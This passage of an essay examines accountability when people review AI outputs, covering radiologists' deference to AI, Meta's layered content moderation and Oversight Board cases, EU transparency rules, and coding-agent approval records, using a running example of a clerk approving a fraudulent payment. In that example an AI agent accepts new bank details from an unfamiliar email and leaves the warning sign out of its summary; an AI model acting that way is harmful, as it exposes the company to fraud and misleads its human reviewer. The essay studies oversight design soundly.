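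### The incentive to defer

Suppose a radiologist is 98% sure that a scan the AI has flagged is normal. Overruling the AI saves the patient from an unnecessary test, but brings the radiologist little benefit and a small risk of a lawsuit that would be hard to defend. Ordering the test has almost no downside for the radiologist. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, makes this argument in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He adds that this caution causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

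A reviewer who always defers to the AI adds nothing to the decision. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 74.0% for the AI's first readings to 80.8% for the final decisions after a human second reading. The whole improvement came from second readers who changed the AI's answer. If fear of the consequences had kept them from doing so, the hospital would have paid for second readings that put a radiologist's name on the AI's answers without changing them.

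Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, call this algorithmic deference and distinguish it from automation bias. A doctor with automation bias believes the machine is right, while a doctor who defers may think it is wrong but follow it anyway for self-protection. Training about the AI's mistakes could correct automation bias, but would do little for a doctor who already knows about those mistakes and fears being blamed. That doctor needs assurance that a well-reasoned disagreement will not be held against them.

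These experiments measured jurors, however, and did not show that doctors change their decisions because they fear how jurors would judge them. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot by Bernstein and colleagues, came closer by varying whether the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. The researchers acknowledge that they could not reproduce the real consequences, since participants knew nobody could sue them. Bernstein told AJMC that the work showed a wrong AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not otherwise have made, but those errors could come from automation bias rather than fear of being sued.

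Other studies have found that doctors follow AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. An AI did better than 78% of them on one measure, but its advice did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave it too little weight. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors included the right kidney diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Doctors rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after using the AI.

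More deference would have helped the patients in those cases. The incentive to defer does the most harm when the reviewer has information the AI lacks, such as what a patient has just said or what a supplier said on the phone.

The clerk's incentives are similar. A clerk who refuses a genuine payment will hear from an angry supplier, while one who approves a payment the agent recommended can point to the recommendation. To counter this, the manager could judge refusals by the clerk's reasons at the time, and accept that a reviewer who checks sensibly will sometimes refuse a genuine payment.

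### Whether a second reading helps the patient

In the Nature Health story, the radiologist missed the bleeding twice. The second reading didn't reduce the harm to the patient, but far fewer jurors found fault. Their judgement may have been reasonable, because negligence depends on how carefully a doctor acted as well as on what happened. But a hospital could exploit such judgements by adding a second reading that reduces lawsuits without catching more disease.

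Bernstein and his colleagues expect two readings to improve diagnosis by preventing anchoring and reducing automation bias. AuntMinnie reports that this is a theory, and Bernstein told AJMC that the question needs more research. A trial by Everett and colleagues gives the idea limited support. Doctors' scores rose when they consulted the AI after giving their own answers, but doctors who consulted it first did at least as well.

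Having the doctor decide first also leaves open what to do when the AI disagrees, as Lawton and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 paper on liability sinks. The doctor must choose between their own judgement and that of a machine whose reasoning may be impossible to inspect. Deciding first makes the disagreement visible, but the doctor needs further evidence to resolve it.

A hospital can check whether its second readings are useful by having the software save the radiologist's first opinion before revealing the AI's. It can then count how many opinions changed and, once patients' outcomes are known, how many changed for the better. If radiologists almost never change their minds, the AI adds time but little accuracy. If they almost always adopt its answer, the first reading may have become a formality. A rushed radiologist could glance at the scan for five seconds, record "normal" and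 wait for the AI, much as doctors click past alerts in prescribing software.

### Information without a recommendation

Lawton and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the difficulty comes from the usual design, in which the AI recommends a treatment and the doctor accepts or replaces it. This reduces the doctor to what they call a sense check on the machine, and wastes the doctor's ability to combine medical knowledge with what a patient says and wants. They also worry about the effect on doctors after an error. Doctors involved in a patient's injury can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress, and often recover partly by learning from what went wrong, which is hard to do if nobody can explain the AI's mistake.

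They proposed two other roles for the AI. It could predict the results of each treatment, or highlight the most relevant data, without recommending anything. For a patient with diabetes, it might estimate future blood-test results and the risk of a heart attack with and without insulin, and the doctor and patient would discuss the figures. A more advanced AI could talk to the patient directly, ask about worries such as injecting insulin, and then join a discussion with the doctor.

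The Shared CAIRE project, run by many of the same researchers, tested these ideas with 21 doctors in England. Each doctor held three mock consultations with actors, deciding whether a patient should start insulin or have a caesarean section. The researchers had written the AI's output in advance, and in some cases made it contradict clinical guidance. The project compared six arrangements:

- no AI
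- an AI that only made a recommendation
- an AI that only gave information, such as the risk of a complication
- an AI that gave both
- an AI that agreed a decision with the patient, which the doctor could sign off or reject
- an AI that talked to the patient and gave the doctor the conversation and a recommendation before the consultation

Doctors generally preferred information without a recommendation. They liked seeing the figures but wanted to know where they came from. Recommendations seemed too simple for complicated cases, and some didn't account for what mattered to the patient, such as a previous traumatic birth. The AI's conversations with patients were less popular, and two doctors complained of having to search the text for anything useful.

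Disagreeing with the AI unsettled several of the doctors. One began second-guessing their judgement. Another felt pressure to start insulin when they would otherwise have continued with changes to the patient's diet and exercise. Removing the recommendation did not entirely solve this, since one doctor who received only information still described disagreeing with it as unpleasant.

Changing the AI's role did not change whom people held responsible. Every doctor expected to be liable if the patient came to harm. The patients, who were played by actors, most often held the doctor responsible in every arrangement they experienced, including the one without an AI. Redesigning the system could give the doctor more control without reducing the doctor's share of the blame, much as in the hospital experiment with the nurse.

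Based on these results, Lawton, Porter and Habli recommend that hospitals use AI tools that inform doctors without recommending a treatment, at least until the law makes it easier to hold developers liable. They also want written guidance that doctors need not defer to an AI, and they oppose treating it as a senior colleague. They warn that hospitals can accidentally turn information back into a recommendation, for example by linking a diagnosis to a protocol that requires a particular treatment. An accounts office would do the same if its agent showed only a risk score but its rules required clerks to refuse every payment scoring above seven.

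The project is better evidence of what doctors find comfortable than of what is good for patients. It was small, no doctor tried more than three of the six arrangements, and it did not measure whether information alone led to more accurate decisions than a recommendation. In the trials with GPT-4 and GPT-5, doctors who received the AI's diagnoses did considerably better than those without them. Withholding a recommendation may therefore protect a doctor's judgement but leave the patient worse off, especially where the AI is more accurate than the doctor and the doctor has no additional information.

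## Dividing a decision across levels of review: content moderation

In a hospital, one doctor usually weighs the AI's answer and makes the decision. A social media platform splits the decision to remove a post among the people who write the rules, the software that enforces them, the moderators, and the staff who hear appeals. The accounts office has a smaller version of the same structure, with a payment policy, an agent, a threshold, a clerk, and a supervisor.

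According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 19.3 million of them automatically, without reaching a moderator. When a removal is wrong, the cause could be a bad rule, a bad threshold, a careless moderator or several of these at once.

### What each level can change

Facebook's software estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Depending on the result, it leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a person. Suppose it removes posts that are at least 95% likely to break a rule, and sends those between 60% and 95% to a moderator. If an engineer lowers the removal threshold to 90%, the software will remove more harmless posts without a moderator seeing them.

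| Level | What it decides | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy team | What the rules forbid | How accurately software and moderators apply them |
| Software and its threshold | Which posts to remove, leave or send to a person | The rules |
| First-line moderator | Whether this post breaks a rule, and which one | The rules, the threshold and which posts arrive |
| Specialist | Difficult cases that need expert knowledge | Cases that nobody passes on |
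| Appeal reviewer | Whether to reverse this decision | Usually, the cause of the mistake |
| Outside body | Whether the platform's decision was right | How the platform works, except by persuasion |

Meta created the best-known outside body, the Oversight Board, to review its decisions. The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta, but its wider recommendations only oblige Meta to respond. EU users can also go to an independent settlement body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Under EU law, such bodies cannot impose a binding result.

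### A cartoon that Facebook removed by mistake

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows how a mistake can pass through most of these levels. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Facebook removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank. These banks store digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have judged to break the rules, so software can find and remove every copy.

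The cartoon broke no rule. A reviewer had mistakenly added it to a bank for criminal organisations, although Meta's procedure for such banks required two reviewers to agree. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal, now citing its rule against inciting violence. Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 times, but each successful appeal restored only one post. The cartoon stayed in the bank, where it could trigger more removals.

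Meta had a system for catching this kind of mistake, and the successful appeals did trigger an alert to an engineering team. But a month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had taken the picture out. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people who could judge the cartoon.

The Oversight Board concluded that the design of the banks had allowed one mistake to spread. Blaming the reviewer who first chose the picture would have missed most of the problem. The Board told Meta to consider providing more staff, training and time for review. It also wanted Meta to check a banked image immediately if decisions based on it were frequently reversed.

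### Wrong decisions that no moderator made

In an early case, the Oversight Board found that Facebook had removed a post on breast cancer symptoms without any human involvement. Facebook's software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese on the image. In the same decision, the Board asked Meta to continuously audit a representative sample of automatic removals. According to the Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), Meta replied that it already did this, but it published nothing to demonstrate it. In its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025), Meta acknowledged removing fifteen more posts about breast cancer by mistake.

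A process can also include a level of review that nobody carries out. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported an AI-generated image of an Indian woman to Instagram as pornography. The report and the user's appeal were formally two separate reviews, but Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours because nobody had looked at it, and then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Board took the case.

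Meta has also added a level of review for certain users. Under its cross-check programme, posts by politicians, celebrities, business partners and others on its lists received extra human review before Meta could remove them. In a December 2022 policy opinion, the Oversight Board found that this review took more than five days on average, and that posts identified as breaking the rules stayed up in the meantime. The Board thought the programme served Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments.

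Extra review makes sense for a post that many people will see because wrongly removing it is more serious, but so is wrongly leaving it up. Under cross-check, a first-line moderator could correctly identify a harmful post and still have no authority to remove it. Similarly, if the accounts office had a list of important suppliers whose payments no clerk could stop, it could hardly blame a clerk for a fraud involving one of them.

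### How a quality score can blame the wrong person

Platforms check moderators by having an auditor judge some of the same posts again. Meta says in its Facebook report that it regularly audits random samples of decisions by software and reviewers against its own expectations of how its policies should apply. A moderator's quality score is typically the share of audited decisions that match the auditor's. Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019), an investigation for The Verge, reported that Facebook's target for contract moderators in Phoenix, Arizona, was 95%.

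Such a score treats every disagreement as the moderator's mistake. Suppose a moderator agrees with the auditor on 98% of posts covered by clear rules, but only 50% of posts covered by an unclear one. If the unclear rule covers a tenth of the posts, the moderator's score is

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.932

or about 93%. The moderator misses the target and may have to retrain, although the real problem is the rule. The company could discover this by having two auditors judge the same posts without seeing each other's answers. If the auditors agree with each other only half the time, nobody should expect moderators to do better.

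The auditor may also start labelling the same kind of post differently. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta estimated that adult nudity and sexual activity had risen from 0.06–0.07% of views on Instagram to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, which affected how they labelled the posts sampled for the estimate. A moderator who kept applying the old interpretation during such a change would look less accurate from one month to the next.

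Time targets cause a similar problem. If a company allows an average of one minute per item, and the software sends a moderator mostly three-minute videos, the moderator has to either miss the target or skip part of the video. A manager who sees only the quality score will conclude that the moderator was careless, just as a manager who sees only the approval of the £48,000 payment will conclude the same about the clerk.

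High scores can also mislead, because a moderator who faithfully applies a bad rule will agree with the auditor every time. Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to train its software, which can then learn the bad rule and apply it to millions of posts.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users some ways to find out how a platform reached a decision and to challenge it. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts someone's content must send them a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. Article 20 lets the user complain to the platform. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Article 42 also requires very large platforms to publish indicators of their software's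 accuracy for each official EU language.

Article 20 sets no minimum time for a person to spend on a complaint and does not define how closely "supervision" must follow each one. Meta's median time for deciding a complaint was 0.9 hours on Facebook and Instagram combined, but that includes time in the queue and does not measure how much attention anyone gave the complaint. A supervisor who signs off hundreds of AI decisions without reading them would be a poor safeguard, like the doctors in the Cigna case. EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reported the European Commission's preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively.

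The disclosures about automation are unreliable too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements of reasons from eight platforms, held in a public database, with the platforms' own summary reports. Both sets of records covered the second half of 2025, and the summary reports had to follow a common EU format for the first time.

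The platforms' summaries and the database often disagreed. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but labelled no statements as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its statements as not automated, although it had often acted almost instantly. YouTube's summary listed about 30 million actions it had taken on its own initiative to enforce its rules on user content, but the database contained only 170,000. If a platform's records cannot reliably show whether a person took part in a decision, they are weak evidence against that person.

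### What published error rates mean

Platforms also reported their software's precision and recall. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software found. Trujillo and colleagues list Facebook's precision as 96% and its recall as 52%. If 1,000 posts break the rules, software with those figures would remove 520 of them and miss 480, and it would also remove about 22 harmless posts.

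Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, which is compatible with a recall of 52% if very few posts break the rules. If only one post in 1,000 did, software that removed nothing would still be right about 99.9% of posts. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and nearly 100% for adverts, so the platforms may not be measuring the same thing.

Meta's claim that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of content needs similar care. The percentage is a share of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta puts at hundreds of billions of items a quarter. If people posted 200 billion items, Meta could wrongly remove almost 200 million of them and the claim would still be true. The actual number may be far smaller, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone.

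The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed since the DSA took effect. Outside settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. People who take a dispute to an outside body probably have stronger cases than most.

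Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 vary widely between rules.

| Rule | Removals made automatically | Restorations as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| All rules | 81% | 35% |

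Complaints led to more reversals under the highly automated rules, but this does not prove the software was worse than the moderators. An appeal reviewer may find it easier to recognise a harmless photograph than to overrule a colleague on whether a joke is bullying. Some restorations also followed complaints from earlier periods, and Meta notes that a restoration does not always correct an error. Across all rules, restorations came to 35% of complaints but 3.3% of removals, because most people never complain.

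Facebook later restored 23.1% of the content it had automatically acted on in Italian, compared with 10.7% in English and 5.9% in Slovenian. If Italian moderators face more complaints than Slovenian ones, the software is the first thing to check. But these figures don't establish that the software is at fault, since Italians may appeal more often. The published rates also don't show whether a reversal was due to the rule, the software, the threshold or a moderator.

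### When AI replaces contract moderators

Platforms are now moving much of this work from people to AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would rely less on the outside companies, such as Accenture, that had supplied it with moderators. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* later reported that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review. For some types of content, Meta expected AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks by the end of 2026.

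Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today. Social Media Today also found that TikTok had 3,738 EU moderators in its report for the first half of 2026, slightly more than six months earlier but 41% fewer than in October 2024. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds of workers and that the platforms are moving some of the work elsewhere. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes how moderators TikTok dismissed are contesting the cuts.

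TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review. According to Social Media Today, TikTok had said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the previous six months were confirmed as correct. If the other 2.4% were mistakes and the rate stayed the same, its software wrongly removed about 2.3 million of the 104 million uploads. To check every automatic removal, each moderator would have needed to review about 26,000 uploads in six months, or about 200 every working day, on top of their other work.

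Using AI may still be an improvement. Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The same article, based on reporting by the Guardian, quotes staff who say that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that wrong decisions have become harder to fix. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian passage about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta and its staff could both be right, since a system can make fewer mistakes than people on average but more in the cases that most need a person.

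Meta leaves the hardest moderation work to people. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that they will continue to write policies, evaluate the AI, and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Before using a new model, Meta also compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. A mistake by one of these reviewers can therefore affect many posts besides the one they reviewed.

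Quality scores become less fair as the easy cases disappear. Take the moderator who scored 93% when an unclear rule covered a tenth of the posts. If AI takes over so many easy posts that the unclear rule now covers 40% of what is left, the same moderator, working exactly as before, scores

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.788

or about 79%. A company that kept the old target could mistake this for a decline in human performance, and use it as a reason to replace the remaining moderators. The same would happen to the clerk if the agent learned to handle every routine payment and escalated only the doubtful ones. The manager would have to set a new target, preferably by testing how well several careful clerks do on the harder payments.

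### Labelling each reversal by where the error entered

A platform could learn much more from appeals if the person who reversed a decision also recorded the level where the error entered and sent the correction there. Meta began to do something similar after the cartoon case. It said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that some of its teams were working on a tool to distinguish technical mistakes, such as a false match by software, from human error, such as a reviewer adding the wrong image.

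Meta's two labels are too few. The cartoon would count as human error, which is accurate but leaves out the alert that nobody acted on. A better record would give one label to the level where the error entered and another to each level that failed to stop it. The reviewers who added the picture would get the first label, and the first appeal and the neglected alert would get the second.

For the £48,000 payment, an investigator could work through these questions.

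| Level | Question | Answer | Who receives the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Did the rules require someone to confirm new bank details with the supplier? | If not, the error entered here | Finance director |
| Agent | Did it change anything it should not have? | Yes, it accepted new details from an email | Developer |
| Threshold | Did the right question reach a person in time? | No, the £10,000 rule escalated the payment two days after the change | Manager |
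| Summary | Did the request show the danger? | No, it mentioned only an updated record | Developer |
| Workload | Was there time to check? | No, a call took twelve minutes and the quota allowed four | Manager |
| Clerk | Would other clerks have refused the same request under the same conditions? | Unknown until the company tests it | Clerk or trainer, if they would |

The clerk comes last because a clerk's performance can be judged only once the conditions are known. If nine out of ten other clerks approve the same request under those conditions, retraining the first one will not prevent the next fraud. If nine refuse it, the first clerk probably made a mistake, and the labels should include it. The other labels still apply, since a payment can go wrong at several levels.

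Labels become more useful as they accumulate. Suppose the office reverses 40 decisions in a month, including genuine payments that clerks wrongly refused, and 24 of the 40 are labeled "summary". The developer then has good evidence that the summary needs rewriting. If the office had recorded only the clerks' names, all 40 reversals would have looked like human errors, and the office would have had reason to train the clerks instead.

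The person who assigns the labels should not be responsible for any level of review, which rules out the manager who set the quota. An auditor or a colleague from another department could label the reversals, and clerks should be able to dispute a label, just as users can appeal a removal.

Posts are harder to label than payments. A bank account either belongs to the supplier or does not, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a cartoon encourages violence. A successful appeal may mean only that a second person read the rule differently. When reviewers keep disagreeing about similar posts, "policy" is usually a better label than "moderator".

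### Whether more levels leave nobody responsible

One objection is that all these levels make matters worse, because each person assumes that another will catch the mistake. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors. Three such reviewers working independently would miss only 6.4%. But if each relaxes because there are two others, and catches only 25%, together they miss 42%, slightly more than the 40% that one reviewer working alone would miss.

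The cartoon supports this objection. Two reviewers had to agree before the picture entered the bank, appeal reviewers overturned the result 210 times, and an alert reached the engineers, yet the picture stayed in the bank. Meta admitted that no single team could apply one solution to all its banks. With the decision split into small parts, nobody seems to have been responsible for removing the picture.

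However, fewer levels of review would not necessarily have helped. Without appeals, the 210 users would have lost their posts and Meta would have had less evidence that anything was wrong. The system lacked a connection between the people who could see the mistake and those who could correct its cause. The Board recommended a time limit for removing a wrongly banked image after an alert. Meta replied that, for some of its banks, it already aimed to identify heavily appealed images within 48 hours. It said it would work towards standards for all its banks, though the time limits would differ between them.

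Meta also planned to extend its "appeals circuit breaker" to more image banks. This feature stops automatic action on an image after a small number of successful appeals, until someone has reviewed the image again. An accounts office could easily copy this by having its system freeze every payment to an account, including those waiting for other clerks, as soon as one clerk confirms that the account belongs to a fraudster.

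The office would still need one named person to answer for the whole process, from the report of a mistake to its correction. That person need not review any payments, but must have the authority to change the threshold, correct a supplier's record and require the developer to fix the agent. The manager is the natural choice for the first two. The third depends on the company's contract with the developer, and someone has to settle those terms before the agent starts work.

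## What the record must show, and how to use it after a failure

The company's record of the £48,000 payment contains an approval, the clerk's name and a time. This proves that someone using the clerk's login pressed a button, but it does not show what was on the screen, whether the clerk opened the invoice, or how many other requests were waiting. Romanchuk and Bondar describe the same problem in software teams, whose systems record an identical approval whether the reviewer read the code or only saw that it had passed its automated tests.

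### Who has to check, according to the contract

Contracts for AI tools usually make the customer responsible for checking the results. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers generally let customers own the tool's output but made them responsible for whether it was correct and legal, however much the agent had done by itself. Replit also requires users to compensate it for losses that result from their use of its platform, and Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 and an amount based on what the customer has paid.

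*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found much the same in the terms of general AI services. All of them made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the rules. None accepted liability for outputs or explained how users could control them.

The customer is usually a company, so these contracts do not bind the clerk, who has probably never seen them. They can still hurt the clerk, because a company that cannot recover a loss from the developer has more reason to blame its own staff. Poor records can also cost the company money. Treude notes that OpenAI protects some business customers against legal claims over its output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A customer with no record of its own settings could find it hard to prove it had kept those features on.

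### No record of the check

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, investigated whether coding agents leave any evidence that customers made the checks their contracts require. They collected 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, including the official documentation for four agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), 18 policy documents from seven providers, and descriptions of the controls on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code.

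They divided the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, proposing it, running automatic checks, reviewing it, approving it, merging it into the main code, and putting it into use. For each event they looked for answers to five questions, which they call dimensions of accountability.

| Dimension | Question | Answer for the £48,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may do this? | The clerk may approve payments above £10,000 |
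| Execution | Who did it, and under whose name? | The agent prepared the payment and the clerk approved it |
| Verification | Who has to check, and does the system wait for the check? | The system waits for the clerk's approval, but not for a phone call |
| Consequence | Who answers for the result under the contract? | Probably the company |
| Record | What evidence remains? | An approval with the clerk's name |

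The contracts have little connection to the documentation. None of the 18 policy documents mentions any of the nine events in the relevant sense. For example, they use "approval" for things such as written approval of a legal settlement. The contracts require customers to check "output" in general, but don't specify when or what would count as proof.

Farrag and Saber found no record, in any of the 36 combinations of tool and event, that anyone had made the required check. GitHub's audit log shows that someone submitted a review, but it has no field for whether they approved the change or only commented on it, or for what they assessed. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days, so a company that investigates a failure seven months after the review cannot use the log to find out who the reviewer was.

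Some controls force a person to act. By default, GitHub will not run certain automated processes on an agent's code until someone with the right permissions clicks a button, but that person can click it without reading the code. Of the 15 mechanisms that hold up work until a check takes place, 13 are optional or can be bypassed.

How far to trust the finding about missing records depends on how well the researchers searched. Farrag and Saber tested eight of their claims that the documentation did not mention something, and readers who had not made the claims refuted five. Saber, who had not yet joined the study as an author, refuted four by reading every page collected for each tool, and a later audit refuted the fifth. The finding about missing records was not among the eight, but it is the same kind of claim, and Farrag and Saber suggest judging it in light of that result. Saber also reread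 the four agents' documentation in full, so an oversight there is less likely, but the paper reports no second reading of GitHub's audit-log pages. A product may also keep records that its documentation does not mention.

The study covers only what companies publish. On what programmers do, Farrag and Saber cite researchers who examined 717 changes proposed by agents. Of the changes that people accepted, 15.4% carried explicit signs of a reviewer's involvement and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Someone may have read that 5.5% carefully and left no trace, so we can't tell from the record whether they were reviewed. This problem predates AI agents, since approvals of human-written code never recorded much about what the reviewer had understood.

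### When software makes the judgement

An approval in Cursor may not reflect any person's view of the change. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but Cursor also offers a feature that rates the risk of each proposed change and approves those within a risk limit the customer sets. The feature withholds approval if another AI reviewer has found a problem that needs a person, and Cursor warns in its documentation that it does not replace a full review. In September 2026, two weeks after Farrag and Saber collected their documents, GitHub announced a similar option, which is off by default.

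Programmers have long used software that approves changes automatically, usually by a simple rule such as accepting any minor update that passes its tests. Cursor's feature instead assesses the change itself. According to Farrag and Saber, its approval looks the same in the documented record as one from a person who has read the code. Cursor's automations can also run under the account of whoever configured them, so an approval could carry the name of someone who never saw the change.

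An accounts office that lets a second agent approve low-risk payments needs to record that software made the judgement, which version it was, and who set the maximum risk. Otherwise an investigator might blame a clerk for a payment that no clerk saw.

### A log entry for the payment

A better record would describe both the decision and the conditions under which it was made. The entry for the £48,000 payment might look like this.

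| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Information the agent had | Monday 09:12: email requests new bank details, from an address this supplier has never used. 09:13: agent replaces the details. | Did the agent have a warning sign that it did not pass on? |
| What it displayed | Saved copy of the screen: "Known supplier. Invoice matches purchase order. Supplier record updated this week." | What could the clerk have learned from the request? |
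| What the clerk opened | Wednesday 14:02 to 14:05: request open for 3 minutes, invoice for 50 seconds. Supplier record not opened. | Did the clerk make the checks the office asks for? |
| Options offered | Approve or refuse | Could the clerk have paused the payment to phone the supplier? |
| Queue at that moment | 23 requests waiting. 68 approved since 09:00, which is 8 behind the pace for 120. | Did the clerk have time to check? |
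| Rules in force and their owner | Payments above £10,000 need approval. Changes to bank details do not. Quota of 120 a day. All set by the accounts manager in March. | Who decided what would reach the clerk, and how fast? |
| Reason given | "Matches purchase order" | What did the clerk think the decision was about? |

The first two fields matter most for judging the developer's responsibility. They show that the agent's input included an unfamiliar email address and that the agent left it out of the summary. If the fraudster had instead broken into the supplier's real email account, the address would have been familiar and the developer would be less responsible.

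The next three fields help establish what the clerk could have done. A clerk who was eight approvals behind, with no button for pausing a payment, had little chance to make a twelve-minute call. The same approval would look much worse if the queue had been empty and the screen had a hold button. The entry records the rules and their owner because a manager may change the rules after a loss, and an investigator could then assume the new ones had applied all along.

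The reason suggests that the clerk thought the decision was about the invoice, when the danger was in the account. Nobody can tell that from the approval alone, and by the time of an inquiry the clerk may not remember one payment among 120.

Ordinary software should write the entry, so that the agent's mistakes do not affect it. Nobody whose decisions appear in the log, including the manager, should be able to change it. The company also has to keep entries long enough to be available in a dispute. A supplier who has not received £48,000 will probably complain within weeks, but the dispute between Patricia Reilly and her employer lasted from 2015 to 2021. The office could delete routine entries after a year and keep those for a disputed payment until the dispute ends, unless the law requires it to keep logs for longer.

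### Surveillance and defensive paperwork

A manager can also use a log of how long each clerk spent on an invoice to find the slowest clerk. People who know that every click may count against them are likely to protect themselves. They might open each email for thirty seconds without reading it, or write "checked all documents" every time. Farrag and Saber mention the related objection that a compulsory record of checking would show that people had complied, but nothing about their judgement.

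The objection holds for fields that the clerk fills in or can easily influence. Time on screen, for example, is weak evidence of attention. But the clerk does not produce the copy of the screen, the size of the queue or the manager's rules, and these fields would often help the clerk most. Recording them also takes no extra work.

If each written reason takes twenty seconds, writing 120 a day takes forty minutes, enough time for three calls to suppliers. The office could ask for reasons only on the half-dozen requests a day that involve new bank details, which would take two minutes a day.

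The company could also limit how it uses the log:

- Managers see totals for the whole team, such as the average queue, but not one clerk's reading times.
- Only someone outside the clerk's line of management may open a named clerk's entries, and only to review a loss or a specific suspicion of dishonesty.
- The clerk receives a copy of anything the reviewer opens, and can comment on it.
- The log records changes that the manager and the developer make to rules and software in as much detail as it records the clerk's clicks.

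Under these limits, a manager cannot see individual reading times and will take longer to notice a clerk who approves everything unread. Test cases can reveal careless checking more directly, because they measure whether clerks catch frauds rather than how long they look at them. Clerks have reason to distrust a promise that the company can withdraw after a large loss, so the limits are more credible in an employment contract or a union agreement.

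### Rebuilding the timeline

After a loss, the company should save the log, the email and the agent's exact version and settings before anyone fixes the fault, because a repair can destroy the only evidence of what went wrong.

The timeline should start well before the approval; otherwise the clerk's decision will be the only human one in it. For this payment, it starts in March, when the manager set the threshold and the quota. The email arrived on Monday at 09:12, and the agent replaced the bank details a minute later. On Wednesday, the agent asked for approval and the clerk gave it.

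The investigator should write beside each event what each person knew at that time. This guards against the hindsight that Lord Summers warned about in Reilly's case. For example, the clerk knew on Wednesday afternoon that the supplier's record had changed, but not that the bank details had changed.

### The substitution test

The next question is whether another competent clerk would have done the same. Safety specialists call this the substitution test. It is part of just culture, an approach that developed largin aviation and later spread to hospitals. Staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but still answer for reckless conduct. If most people with the same training would have done the same under the same conditions, punishing one of them is unfair and will not prevent the next accident.

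Investigators often apply the test by imagining what a typical colleague would have done, but they are as prone to hindsight bias as anyone else. With the log, the company can run the test on real people by showing other clerks the same screen, with the same buttons and the same four minutes to decide, and counting how many approve.

Everyone in the office will have heard about the fraud, so the company should change the supplier's name and the amount, or use clerks from another branch. It should also hide the request among a few hours of ordinary ones, since clerks who receive a single request and know that someone is watching will examine it far more closely than the original clerk could. Ten clerks are enough to reveal a large problem but not to measure it precisely; if eight of them approve the request, the true proportion who would approve it could plausibly be between 44% and 97%.

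A common mistake can still be unacceptable. If eight of ten clerks ignore a clear instruction to phone the supplier, even though they have time to do it, the whole office has a bad habit. The clerk under review is no worse than the others, but the other clerks also need to change, and the manager has to explain why nobody noticed the habit.

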